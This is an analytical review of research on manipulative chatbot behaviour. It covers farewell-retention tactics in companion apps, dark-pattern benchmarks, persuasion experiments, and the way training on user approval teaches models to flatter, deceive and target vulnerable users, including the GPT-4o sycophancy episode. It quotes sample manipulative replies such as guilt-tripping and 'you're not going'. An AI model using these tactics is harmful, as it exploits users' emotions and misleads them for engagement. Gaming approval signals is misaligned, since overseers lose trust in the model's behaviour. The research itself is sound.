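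They attribute the manipulation to the design choices and training that shape the model's answers, without claiming that the model intends anything. They call authorship "diffuse" because data, training goals and prompts all contribute. This preserves Fogg's question but moves it to an earlier stage. An investigator can't find the author of the sulky line, but can ask who set the training goal, who wrote the character's instructions, and who kept the app running after its logs showed such lines.

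Some ordinary interface patterns also have no deliberate author, such as those that an A/B-testing tool installs automatically. In a study by Krauß and colleagues (2025), cited in *SusBench* (2025), ChatGPT put deceptive designs into websites it was building, without being asked and without warning. Once a site is online, these model-made patterns are as fixed and visible as any others. *SusBench* tests how easily dark patterns influence AI agents that use computers for people. Such an agent may eventually have to get past dark patterns that another model designed, for example on a cancellation screen.

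### What users notice

Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. Participants easily spotted strong violations, such as a chatbot posing as an authority or starting sexual roleplay. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or considered them normal for a chatbot. Some recognised a pattern but still liked it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

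The participants also disagreed about who was responsible. Some blamed the company or its developers, some the model itself, and some the user, and many described responsibility as shared or unclear. All the participants were aged 18 to 29, and many were studying or working in computing, so the study is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one is. They judged prepared examples, not conversations with a chatbot they had used for months.

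Fogg thought the best way to address the ethics of persuasive computers was to teach the public how they work, so that people could recognise the tactics. Later evidence suggests this isn't enough. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people who recognised manipulative designs still reported being influenced by them, and a similar result for manipulative answers from language models.

### Borrowing between design and safety research

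AI safety and design research have borrowed from each other, though they use different terms. When Google DeepMind's researchers define manipulation, they cite work on digital technology that Susser and colleagues wrote before the current chatbots existed. Researchers at AI safety organisations built DarkBench, the first benchmark of dark patterns in language models. According to *AI Watchdog*, it found such patterns in about half of conversations across 14 models. Shi and colleagues, who are mostly design researchers, then took two of their types of dark pattern from DarkBench: constant agreement and the promotion of particular brands.

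DarkBench doesn't address some of the design researchers' questions. It uses a language model to judge other models' answers, and Shi and colleagues object that this can't show whether people notice the patterns or how they interpret them. *AI Watchdog* describes a later benchmark, ImpactBench, as an attempt to get closer to measuring effects on people by simulating longer, adversarial conversations.

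A design study in which 34 people look at prepared examples can't measure how often a model produces a pattern, whereas researchers can run an automated benchmark thousands of times and compare one version of a model with the next. But Shi and colleagues say that existing AI risk frameworks mostly focus on harm in a model's content or capabilities, and can miss tactics that steer people through accurate, seemingly helpful text.

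Neither method automatically shows who chose a pattern. A benchmark run without the deployer's instructions might never elicit the companion app's sulky line.

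## Manipulative patterns found in chatbot products

In the earlier example, the companion app's reply to the user's goodbye combined three tactics: surprise that she was leaving, a hint that it had more to tell her, and a complaint about being left alone. Researchers have found all three in real products and measured how long each one keeps people talking.

### Goodbyes in six companion apps

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a last chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a search of three sets of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". The search found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

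To see what apps do with that chance, they audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although no human users sent them. The researchers recorded 1,200 replies, 200 from each app. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics and almost always agreed.

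| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going", after the character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
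| Ignoring the goodbye | A new question about the user's favourite film (a made-up example) | 3% |

The shares for each tactic add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, used none.

Accounts of the audit give different totals. One version of the paper gives 43% in its abstract and 37.4% in its results. The lower figure matches the counts, 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. With Flourish included, the share is 31%. The paper doesn't explain the 43%, but leaving out Chai as well gives 347 of 800, or 43.4%, so the figure may come from an earlier count. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported "more than 37 percent", and De Freitas (2026), in a summary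 for a webinar also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, wrote "over one-third".

These percentages describe replies to a goodbye, and most conversations end without a goodbye. If users say goodbye in 12% of conversations and chatbots answer 37% of those goodbyes with one of the tactics, a user would see a tactic in about 4% of conversations. For someone who says goodbye half the time, the figure would be nearly 20%.

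### The app that let people leave

De Freitas and colleagues included Flourish as a contrast and expected it to behave better. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and sold no premium add-ons at the time. They found no manipulation in it and concluded that manipulative design "is not inevitable".

That conclusion is sound if it means only that a chatbot can act as a companion without pressuring users to stay. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate in this kind of test is probably below 1.5%. A company therefore could not plausibly argue that language models inevitably produce such replies.

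Flourish provides weaker evidence about why the apps differed, or how a change would affect the other companies. It offers a single wellness companion, whereas on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by users, and one written as a jealous lover is unlikely to answer a goodbye with "take care". Character.ai could still add a rule about farewells, but the Flourish example doesn't show how many users would mind.

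Chai and PolyBuzz are more closely comparable, since both offer a range of characters and carry advertising, yet Chai's rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. However, the researchers automated new conversations through a programming interface only on Chai and Flourish, the two apps with the lowest rates. If that interface left out some of the instructions the ordinary app gives its model, the method would explain part of the gap.

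### What the farewells did to people

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with US adults. The abstract gives a total of 3,300 participants, but the final samples add up to 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. The software then told them their required time was over and had them send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. A button to end the conversation appeared, but people could stay for up to ten more minutes.

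| Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five tactics increased messages, words and time. The widely quoted rise of "up to 14 times" comes from the last row, where the difference between 3.60 and 0.23 is more than 14 times 0.23. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone replied to the friendly goodbye. In absolute terms, the strongest tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds.

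The friendly goodbye also closed the conversation, while the fear-of-missing-out line ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") practically requires an answer. No group received an honest reason to stay, so part of the effect may come from inviting a reply rather than from manipulation. The participants also had not decided to leave for their own reasons, and someone who had, such as a person with a bus to catch, might be harder to keep in the conversation.

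The second experiment, with 1,160 people, repeated the comparison between the friendly goodbye and the fear-of-missing-out line. The line worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need an established relationship. But in both cases the chatbot was new to the participants, so the result is weak evidence about a companion someone has talked to every night for a year.

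### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the first experiment, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when Jessie's last message arrived. The researchers used mediation analysis, which checks whether a message changed a feeling and whether that feeling was associated with staying longer.

Curiosity partly explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger partly explained the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, which fits people staying briefly to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain any of the effects. In the second experiment, people who saw the fear-of-missing-out line after a long chat scored 68 out of 100 for curiosity, compared with 52 for the other group, while enjoyment was about 57 in both groups.

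The finding on enjoyment matters because a company could otherwise say that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. It is less certain than the finding that people stayed longer, because the researchers could randomly assign messages but not feelings. The finding on guilt is even less certain. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that one short conversation would create enough closeness for guilt to keep people there. The woman with the companion app has that closeness, so guilt may well affect how long she stays.

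The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after one of the tactics. In three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was polite about it. After Jessie's text described grabbing one participant by the arm, that person suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST". In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), the researcher Michal Luria says that nearly all users realise they are talking to a chatbot, but that this knowledge doesn't change how their brains respond.

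In the third experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange from an app by a fictional company, then rated how likely they would be to stop using it on a 100-point scale. A neutral ending scored 46, restraint 74 and emotional neglect 70. The fear-of-missing-out line scored 43, no different from the neutral ending. Of the three tactics, it held people longest and seemed least likely to drive users away.

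Participants rated the line as more manipulative than a neutral ending, but they didn't hold it against the company. So users seem better at spotting this tactic than De Freitas suggested when he told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" it. In a 2026 summary, De Freitas adds that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity, so recognising the tactic may offer some protection.

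### DarkBench

People download companion apps for company, so clinginess in those apps may be weak evidence about general assistants. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from five companies, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The researchers wrote prompts meant to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, then used language models to write more like them, for a total of 660. Each model answered each prompt once. Three of the tested models judged whether each reply contained the pattern, and human experts reviewed the judgements.

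The table gives the percentage of replies that contained each pattern. Each company's figures are averages across its models, except Meta's, which come from a single model.

| Pattern | What the judges looked for | All | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A summary or rewrite that changes the user's meaning | 79 | 79 | 93 | 64 | 90 | 84 |
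| User retention | Attempts to build a sense of friendship | 77 | 64 | 84 | 80 | 97 | 79 |
| Harmful generation | Willingness to produce harmful content | 55 | 23 | 46 | 76 | 68 | 86 |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggestions that the chatbot is a person | 35 | 10 | 47 | 33 | 60 | 63 |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29 | 19 | 32 | 52 | 26 | 5 |
| Sycophancy | Dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | 13 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 24 | 28 |
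| Average | | 48 | 33 | 52 | 53 | 61 | 58 |

Kran and colleagues designed every prompt to provoke a dark pattern, so the overall figure of 48% does not measure how often dark patterns occur in ordinary conversations. The comparison between companies is more informative, since all the models were tested on the same prompts. Models from the same company tended to score alike, and Kran and colleagues suggest that the rates may reflect each developer's values and policies.

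Harmful generation doesn't belong in the average, because a user who asks for a fake news story and gets one hasn't been steered toward anything. Kran and colleagues defend the category by arguing that harmful output has no benefits, which is a reason to measure it but not to call it manipulation. Without it, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, and Mistral's average falls below Google's.

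The "sneaking" category is also doubtful because a summary that changes the user's meaning may serve an agenda or may just be a bad summary. The judges saw only the text, so much of this category could measure incompetence. The name "user retention" is misleading too, since no users took part and retention was never measured.

DarkBench uses single prompts, so it can't capture behaviour that develops over a conversation, such as how a chatbot responds when a user tries to leave after an hour of intimate talk. It also collects only one reply per prompt, so it is likely to miss rare behaviour. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test products' private system prompts, so the results describe models more than apps. They name confirmshaming and nagging as patterns that DarkBench leaves out and that other products may show.

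### What changed in DarkBench+

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten categories, 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and nearly 40 models. One new category, "asymmetry abuse", covers models that exploit a user's admitted ignorance to recommend what suits the developer or a third party. Another, "substantive evasion", covers dodging a hard question while appearing to answer it. Two more apply only to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. One covers displays of reasoning that make an answer seem more reliable than it is, and the other covers fallacies in the reasoning itself.

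Across the eight general categories, models showed a dark pattern in about 28% of replies in Chinese and 29% in English. User retention was again very common, at 72% and 75%. Claude Opus 4 did best, with averages of 18% in Chinese and 12% in English when reasoning, and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B did worst, with 37% and 44%. On the two categories for reasoning models, the average was about 27%. Some models' rates differed markedly between languages. For example, DeepSeek-V3 was sycophantic in 26% of its English replies, three times its rate in Chinese.

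The fall from 48% to 29% is weak evidence of progress, because the two tests gave very different results for the same model. Llama 3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 61% on DarkBench and 30% to 32% on DarkBench+. Its rate of anthropomorphization was 60% on DarkBench, but on DarkBench+ it was 5% in Chinese and zero in English. Different prompts and judges probably account for most of the gap, so a percentage from either benchmark is useful mainly for comparing models on the same test.

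Liu and colleagues also left refusals out of the total when calculating rates. A model that refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and gives a harmful answer to 10 of the other 20 would have a rate of 50%, though it produced harmful content only 10% of the time. This is especially unfair to cautious models, and it matters because DarkBench+ kept harmful generation as a category. The results also don't describe the chatbots people were using by late 2026, since the newest models tested date from 2025.

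### Thirty-seven patterns, some of them hypothetical

Benchmarks evaluate text, but a chatbot product also has buttons, default settings, notifications and prices. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, cover the whole product. They collected dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games, robots and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. They list 37 patterns in five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading users, prolonging engagement, creating false emotional connection, and pressing people to spend.

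Several examples involve features that someone must have designed. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session, in a pop-up with a large black "Keep chatting" button. The option to stop is small, plain text that reads "This was helpful". Replika rewards people for logging in on consecutive days. It also sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that required a paid subscription to view.

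Other examples come from generated text. When a tester asked Meta AI to keep a secret, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although company staff may be able to read chats. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers about what it could reveal next. These teasers resemble the fear-of-missing-out farewells, but they come from a general assistant and appear even when the user hasn't said goodbye.

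The report does not estimate how often the patterns occur, and its examples show only that a pattern can occur. Some of the patterns are predictions. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies time advertisements to users' moments of weakness, and had not seen a chatbot demand payment to preserve a user's saved memories. They included both because companies would have the means and the motive.

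Starting from a list of known patterns also makes it easy to overcount them. ChatGPT and Claude responded to a question about furniture by asking for the room's dimensions, and the report counts this as extracting personal data. It labels ChatGPT's offer to interpret lab results "Safety Blackmail", although ChatGPT advised the user to leave out their name. A good adviser would ask for the same information. Whether the request is manipulative depends on what the company does with the answer, which the transcript can't show.

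Joshi and colleagues partly allow for this by distinguishing features that may be welcome if they have safeguards from features that companies should avoid. They suggest making role-play and simulated emotion opt-in, so that people could still choose to talk to a lonely character, but someone who only wanted help with a cover letter would not get one by default.

### Emotional dependence over time

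The effects of repeated use are a larger worry than an extra minute and a half after a goodbye, which is a small harm, if it is one at all. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, followed chatbot users over time. It examined how loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use related to the user's behaviour, the model's behaviour and the user's perception of AI.

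Joshi and colleagues cite the trial as showing that extensive use can increase loneliness, isolate people from their social circles and deepen their dependence on chatbots. They also cite research in which chatbots reduced loneliness, including earlier work by De Freitas. The two findings are compatible, since a chatbot may comfort someone in the short term and still replace a friend over several months.

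Heavy chatbot use is hard to interpret, however, because it may be partly a result of loneliness. The trial's researchers argue that high usage alone can't explain how chatbots affect people, because the effects depend on how both the user and the chatbot behave.

They also point to earlier research on Replika, in which emotional dependence often involved seeing the chatbot as something with needs that the user had to meet. The "emotional neglect" farewells directly encourage that belief. They were among the weakest tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, but it measured how much longer people stayed after a single conversation. A farewell that gets someone to stay only slightly longer could still make them feel responsible for the app later, and detecting that would take a trial that varied the farewells over weeks or months.

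### Advertising and shopping agents

Chatbots can also influence what people buy. Joshi and colleagues report that ChatGPT recommended products and directed users to particular websites even before OpenAI announced in 2026 that its free versions would carry advertisements. Users could rarely tell whether a suggestion came from their chat history, ordinary search results, a commercial arrangement or the model's training.

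On a search page, a sponsored result usually appears beside unsponsored ones, and a sceptical shopper can scroll past it. A chatbot may recommend a product in the same friendly paragraph that answers the question. Joshi and colleagues want companies to label paid recommendations clearly and never use emotional attachment to drive purchases. A label works well for a separate advertisement, but less well if payment has influenced which facts the answer includes, because then there is no single sentence to label.

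Chatbots can steer users even when no advertiser is involved. In DarkBench, OpenAI's models favoured their own company's products in about half of their replies to prompts designed to elicit this, compared with about one in twenty for Mistral's models. In DarkBench+, the rate of asymmetry abuse was about 18%. Joshi and colleagues also cite Liang and colleagues (2025), who found that models recommended products more favourably than their internal assessments justified.

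When an agent buys things for people, they no longer compare the options themselves. Suppose a man asks an agent to order a replacement water filter. It buys a $28 filter that earns the agent's operator a 10% commission, when an equivalent one costs $22 and earns the operator nothing. The man pays $6 more than he needed to, the operator gains $2.80, and he never sees the cheaper filter. In May 2026 Joshi and colleagues stopped short of calling chatbots' recommendations "sneaky purchases" because chatbots did not control users' shopping carts, but that reason does not apply to an agent with a payment card.

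An auditor could make the same request hundreds of times and record what the agent buys, but would need to know the commissions to tell a biased choice from a poor one. The operator could run a better test by changing the commission at random and checking whether the agent's choices changed with it. To find out whether customers notice paid recommendations, a researcher could add one to a random half of otherwise identical answers, then ask people what they had seen and whether they trusted it.

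### Whether anyone chose the pattern

The audit shows that manipulative farewells occur, and the experiments show that they hold people's attention. They probably also raise revenue, at least in the short run, for apps that carry advertising, such as PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai. But the experiments didn't measure revenue, and the cruder tactics made people say they would leave the app.

Neither method shows that anybody decided to use the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but later list as open questions whether the behaviour results from optimisation or developers' prompts, or is a side effect of training, and whether designers know about it. Kran and colleagues overstate their findings when their abstract says that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, since testing a model's replies can't show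 whether its developers designed it to give them.

The farewell data are weak evidence against deliberate design. Premature exit was the most common tactic in the audit but one of the weakest in the experiment. Fear of missing out was by far the strongest, but made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. A company that had tested its farewells for session length would presumably have ended up using fear of missing out more and premature exit less. The evidence is weak because companies may care more about whether users return the next day, and regular users may respond differently from paid participants.

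Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between platforms point to underlying design choices, even where the model wrote a particular sentence. This is convincing for features that somebody had to build, such as a login streak or an oversized button, but less convincing for sentences. Two companies' chatbots might differ only because the companies picked different models, without either having thought about how its chatbot handles goodbyes.

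Internal records could settle the matter, but outsiders can still learn something by repeating the audit. A company may not have known in early 2025 what its characters were saying to people who tried to leave, but the study that named PolyBuzz and counted 118 such replies has been public since 2025. If a new test of 200 goodbyes found a similar number today, it would not show where the replies first came from, but the company could hardly claim to be unaware of them.

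## How training and instructions make a chatbot manipulative

Even if no person wrote the companion app's sulky goodbye, it depended on several things. The model had to be able to write such a line, as almost any current model can. Its training had to reward lines of that kind, or at least not discourage them. The system prompt may have asked for a character who hates being alone. The product also had to put that character in conversation with a tired user who wanted to go to bed. The capability framing focuses on what the model can do and the design framing on the rest, but the amount of harm depends on all of these factors.

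### The chain as a formula

A rough estimate of the harm multiplies four factors:

Expected harm = conversations × rate of manipulative attempts × success per attempt × harm per success

Suppose the companion app hosts 10 million conversations a month and tries to stop the user from leaving in 4% of them. Suppose one attempt in four works, and the user loses 20 minutes of sleep each time. The 4% combines the audit of companion apps with data on how often people say goodbye, and the other values are assumptions. Users would then lose 10,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 × 20 = 2,000,000 minutes of sleep a month, or about 33,000 hours.

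If the company switched to a more persuasive model and the success rate rose from 25% to 30%, the loss would grow by a fifth, to 40,000 hours. If it instead told the character to let people leave, and attempts fell from 4% to 0.4%, the loss would shrink to about 3,300 hours. These changes are also assumed, but a tenfold difference in attempts is realistic, since the audited apps used manipulative tactics in 0% to 59% of their replies to goodbyes.

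| Factor | What a capability test measures | What a design audit measures |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Nothing | Usage, if the company shares its data |
| Rate of attempts | Propensity under the testers' instructions | The rate in the product as sold, with its own system prompt |
| Success per attempt | Efficacy on paid volunteers | Little, unless the company compares versions on real users |
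| Harm per success | Mild substitutes, such as signing a petition | Complaints, spending and time, usually incomplete |

Changing one factor in the formula may change another. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, the share of replies containing them more than tripled, but success on policy questions hardly changed. Someone who raised only the attempt rate in the formula would have predicted more than three times the harm. Frequent attempts may also drive users away, reducing the number of conversations.

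### What makes a model more persuasive

Success per attempt seems to be the factor most clearly attributable to the model itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured what changes it in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed politics for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

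| What differed | Change in persuasive effect | Effect it started from |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | +1.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Post-training that picks the most persuasive of several drafts, on open models | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same method on leading companies' models | +0.6 | 9.8 |
| Post-training that copies successful conversations, on open models | +0.3 (not significant) | 7.3 |
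| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a prompt just to be persuasive | +2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 | 8.5 |

For the draft-picking method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 drafts and sent the one with the highest score. The method raised the persuasive effect of a version of Llama small enough for a laptop from about 6 points to 9, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

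An even bigger difference appeared between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, while the researchers' trend line implies that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than the older one's. When its prompt told it to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for maximum persuasion would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

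The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A company that trains a chatbot to be persuasive could therefore make it mislead people more often without ever asking it to deceive anyone.

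### What "capability" means if choices move it

If training and prompts can affect a model's persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in scale does, a single number for persuasiveness leaves out a lot, because it depends on who set the model up and for what purpose.

One could define capability as the most that anyone can get out of a model. Testers would then have to train and prompt the model to be persuasive themselves, as OpenAI planned to do in 2023. This definition suits a framework concerned with theft and misuse, because a thief can retrain a stolen model. But it would make a small model on a laptop look about as dangerous as a leading company's model from the year before, and capability thresholds mostly apply to new frontier models.

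Capability could instead mean what a model does in the product people use. That is closer to what matters to the woman with the companion app, but it can change whenever somebody edits the system prompt. Even typing speed affects it. In the later experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, although the conversations lasted just as long and the model was no less able.

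The underlying model still matters. Among open models given the same post-training, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. Draft-picking did much less for the leading companies' models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar. A nine-minute argument about politics is poor evidence about skills that might depend more on scale, such as keeping up a relationship for months. A sensible report of a persuasion test would give a range, from the model as sold to the model after determined training to persuade, and list the settings behind each figure.

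### Training a model on users' approval

In the *Science* experiments, researchers told models to persuade people and changed how persuasive they were. Training can also affect whether a chatbot tries to manipulate people at all. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what might happen if a company trained a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model towards the replies the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked.

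Within a few rounds, the model was behaving badly in all four settings tested. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users who wanted to go back to drugs. When a booking tool failed, it told customers the booking had gone through. It left out the risks when people asked whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. In each case the bad reply earned better ratings, at least in the short run.

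Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

This kind of targeting can make average figures in the harm formula badly misleading. Suppose an attempt works on 90% of a vulnerable 2% of users and on 5% of everyone else. A test on randomly chosen people would find a success rate of 6.7%. Among a million users, a chatbot that made 20,000 attempts at random would succeed about 1,300 times, while one that aimed them all at the vulnerable users would succeed 18,000 times. The formula still works if "success per attempt" refers to the people the chatbot targets, but a laboratory test on ordinary volunteers can't supply that figure.

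The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data to the training mix had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead began talking customers out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

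These experiments show that training on user approval can teach a chatbot to manipulate, but they do not measure how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded, and simulated users may reward things that people would not. They reply that a few real users who reward harmful answers are enough for the problem to arise. This is a good reason to study real feedback, as other researchers have since done.

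### What happened with real feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest real-world test, in which Meta trained versions of its chatbot to win "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. The researchers picked hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. They combined a score for predicted hearts with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tried two weights for the hearts. They compared the resulting versions with an ordinary one, testing each on at least a million live prompts.

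| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score fell as well. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be most attached to the chatbot. At the higher weight, the model also began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes in every reply, because people often give a heart to a warm closing message.

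Meta's chatbot did the reverse of the companion app, hurrying users out of conversations because it was rewarded for pleasant endings. A chatbot rewarded for longer sessions might well learn to act hurt when users try to leave. Han and colleagues mention other signals a company could use, including whether a user continues the conversation or returns the next day. The signal a company chooses may therefore determine which kind of manipulation, if any, its chatbot learns.

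El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested other training rewards on simulated audiences. Training that raised sales by 6.3% also raised deceptive marketing by 14.0%, and training that raised social media engagement by 7.5% also raised disinformation by 188.6%. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful, so a system prompt may not fully undo what training has rewarded.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average.

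The ratings also depended on whether people noticed the harm. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings. Those who had acted on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, often regretted it, and their ratings were below average. Training a model on thumbs ratings can therefore discourage the harms that users recognise while reinforcing those they don't.

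Better training can reduce the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A preference model predicts which answers people will prefer and provides a score for training. Choosing the answers this model rated highest did not substantially raise or lower the share of harmful ones, so it avoided the worst effect of relying on raw user approval.

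### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened when it used this kind of feedback in ChatGPT. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days of the faulty update, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more technical detail.

OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o regularly, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. The April update combined several changes, including to how the model used memory, recent data and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to decide which answers to make more likely. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

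In a made-up example, the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. If it counts for only half, the flattering answer scores higher by half a point, so the training favours flattery though nobody has asked for it. OpenAI did not publish the real weights of its signals.

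Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had no test for it that could delay a launch. Its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process either. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

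OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April, nine days after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which it said reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days' exposure was considerable.

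The first account says OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to train its models, but the second says the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but the company doesn't explain how, so outsiders can't tell whether it was trying something new or giving more weight to something it had used for years.

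OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it considers often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Whether nobody chose it

ChatGPT's users disagree about the cause of its flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users called it a side effect of training, others called it a business decision to keep people engaged, and a few blamed users themselves. A company that says nobody chose the behaviour may mean that it didn't want the result, that it couldn't have known, or that it stopped once it did know, and the evidence for each of these claims differs.

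OpenAI probably did not intend ChatGPT to be sycophantic. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days even though users in the test had liked it. But OpenAI did want to give people answers they would like, and flattery is an effective way to do that. On Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence, trying to please users in this way would count as manipulation if OpenAI didn't care whether the answers gave them good reasons.

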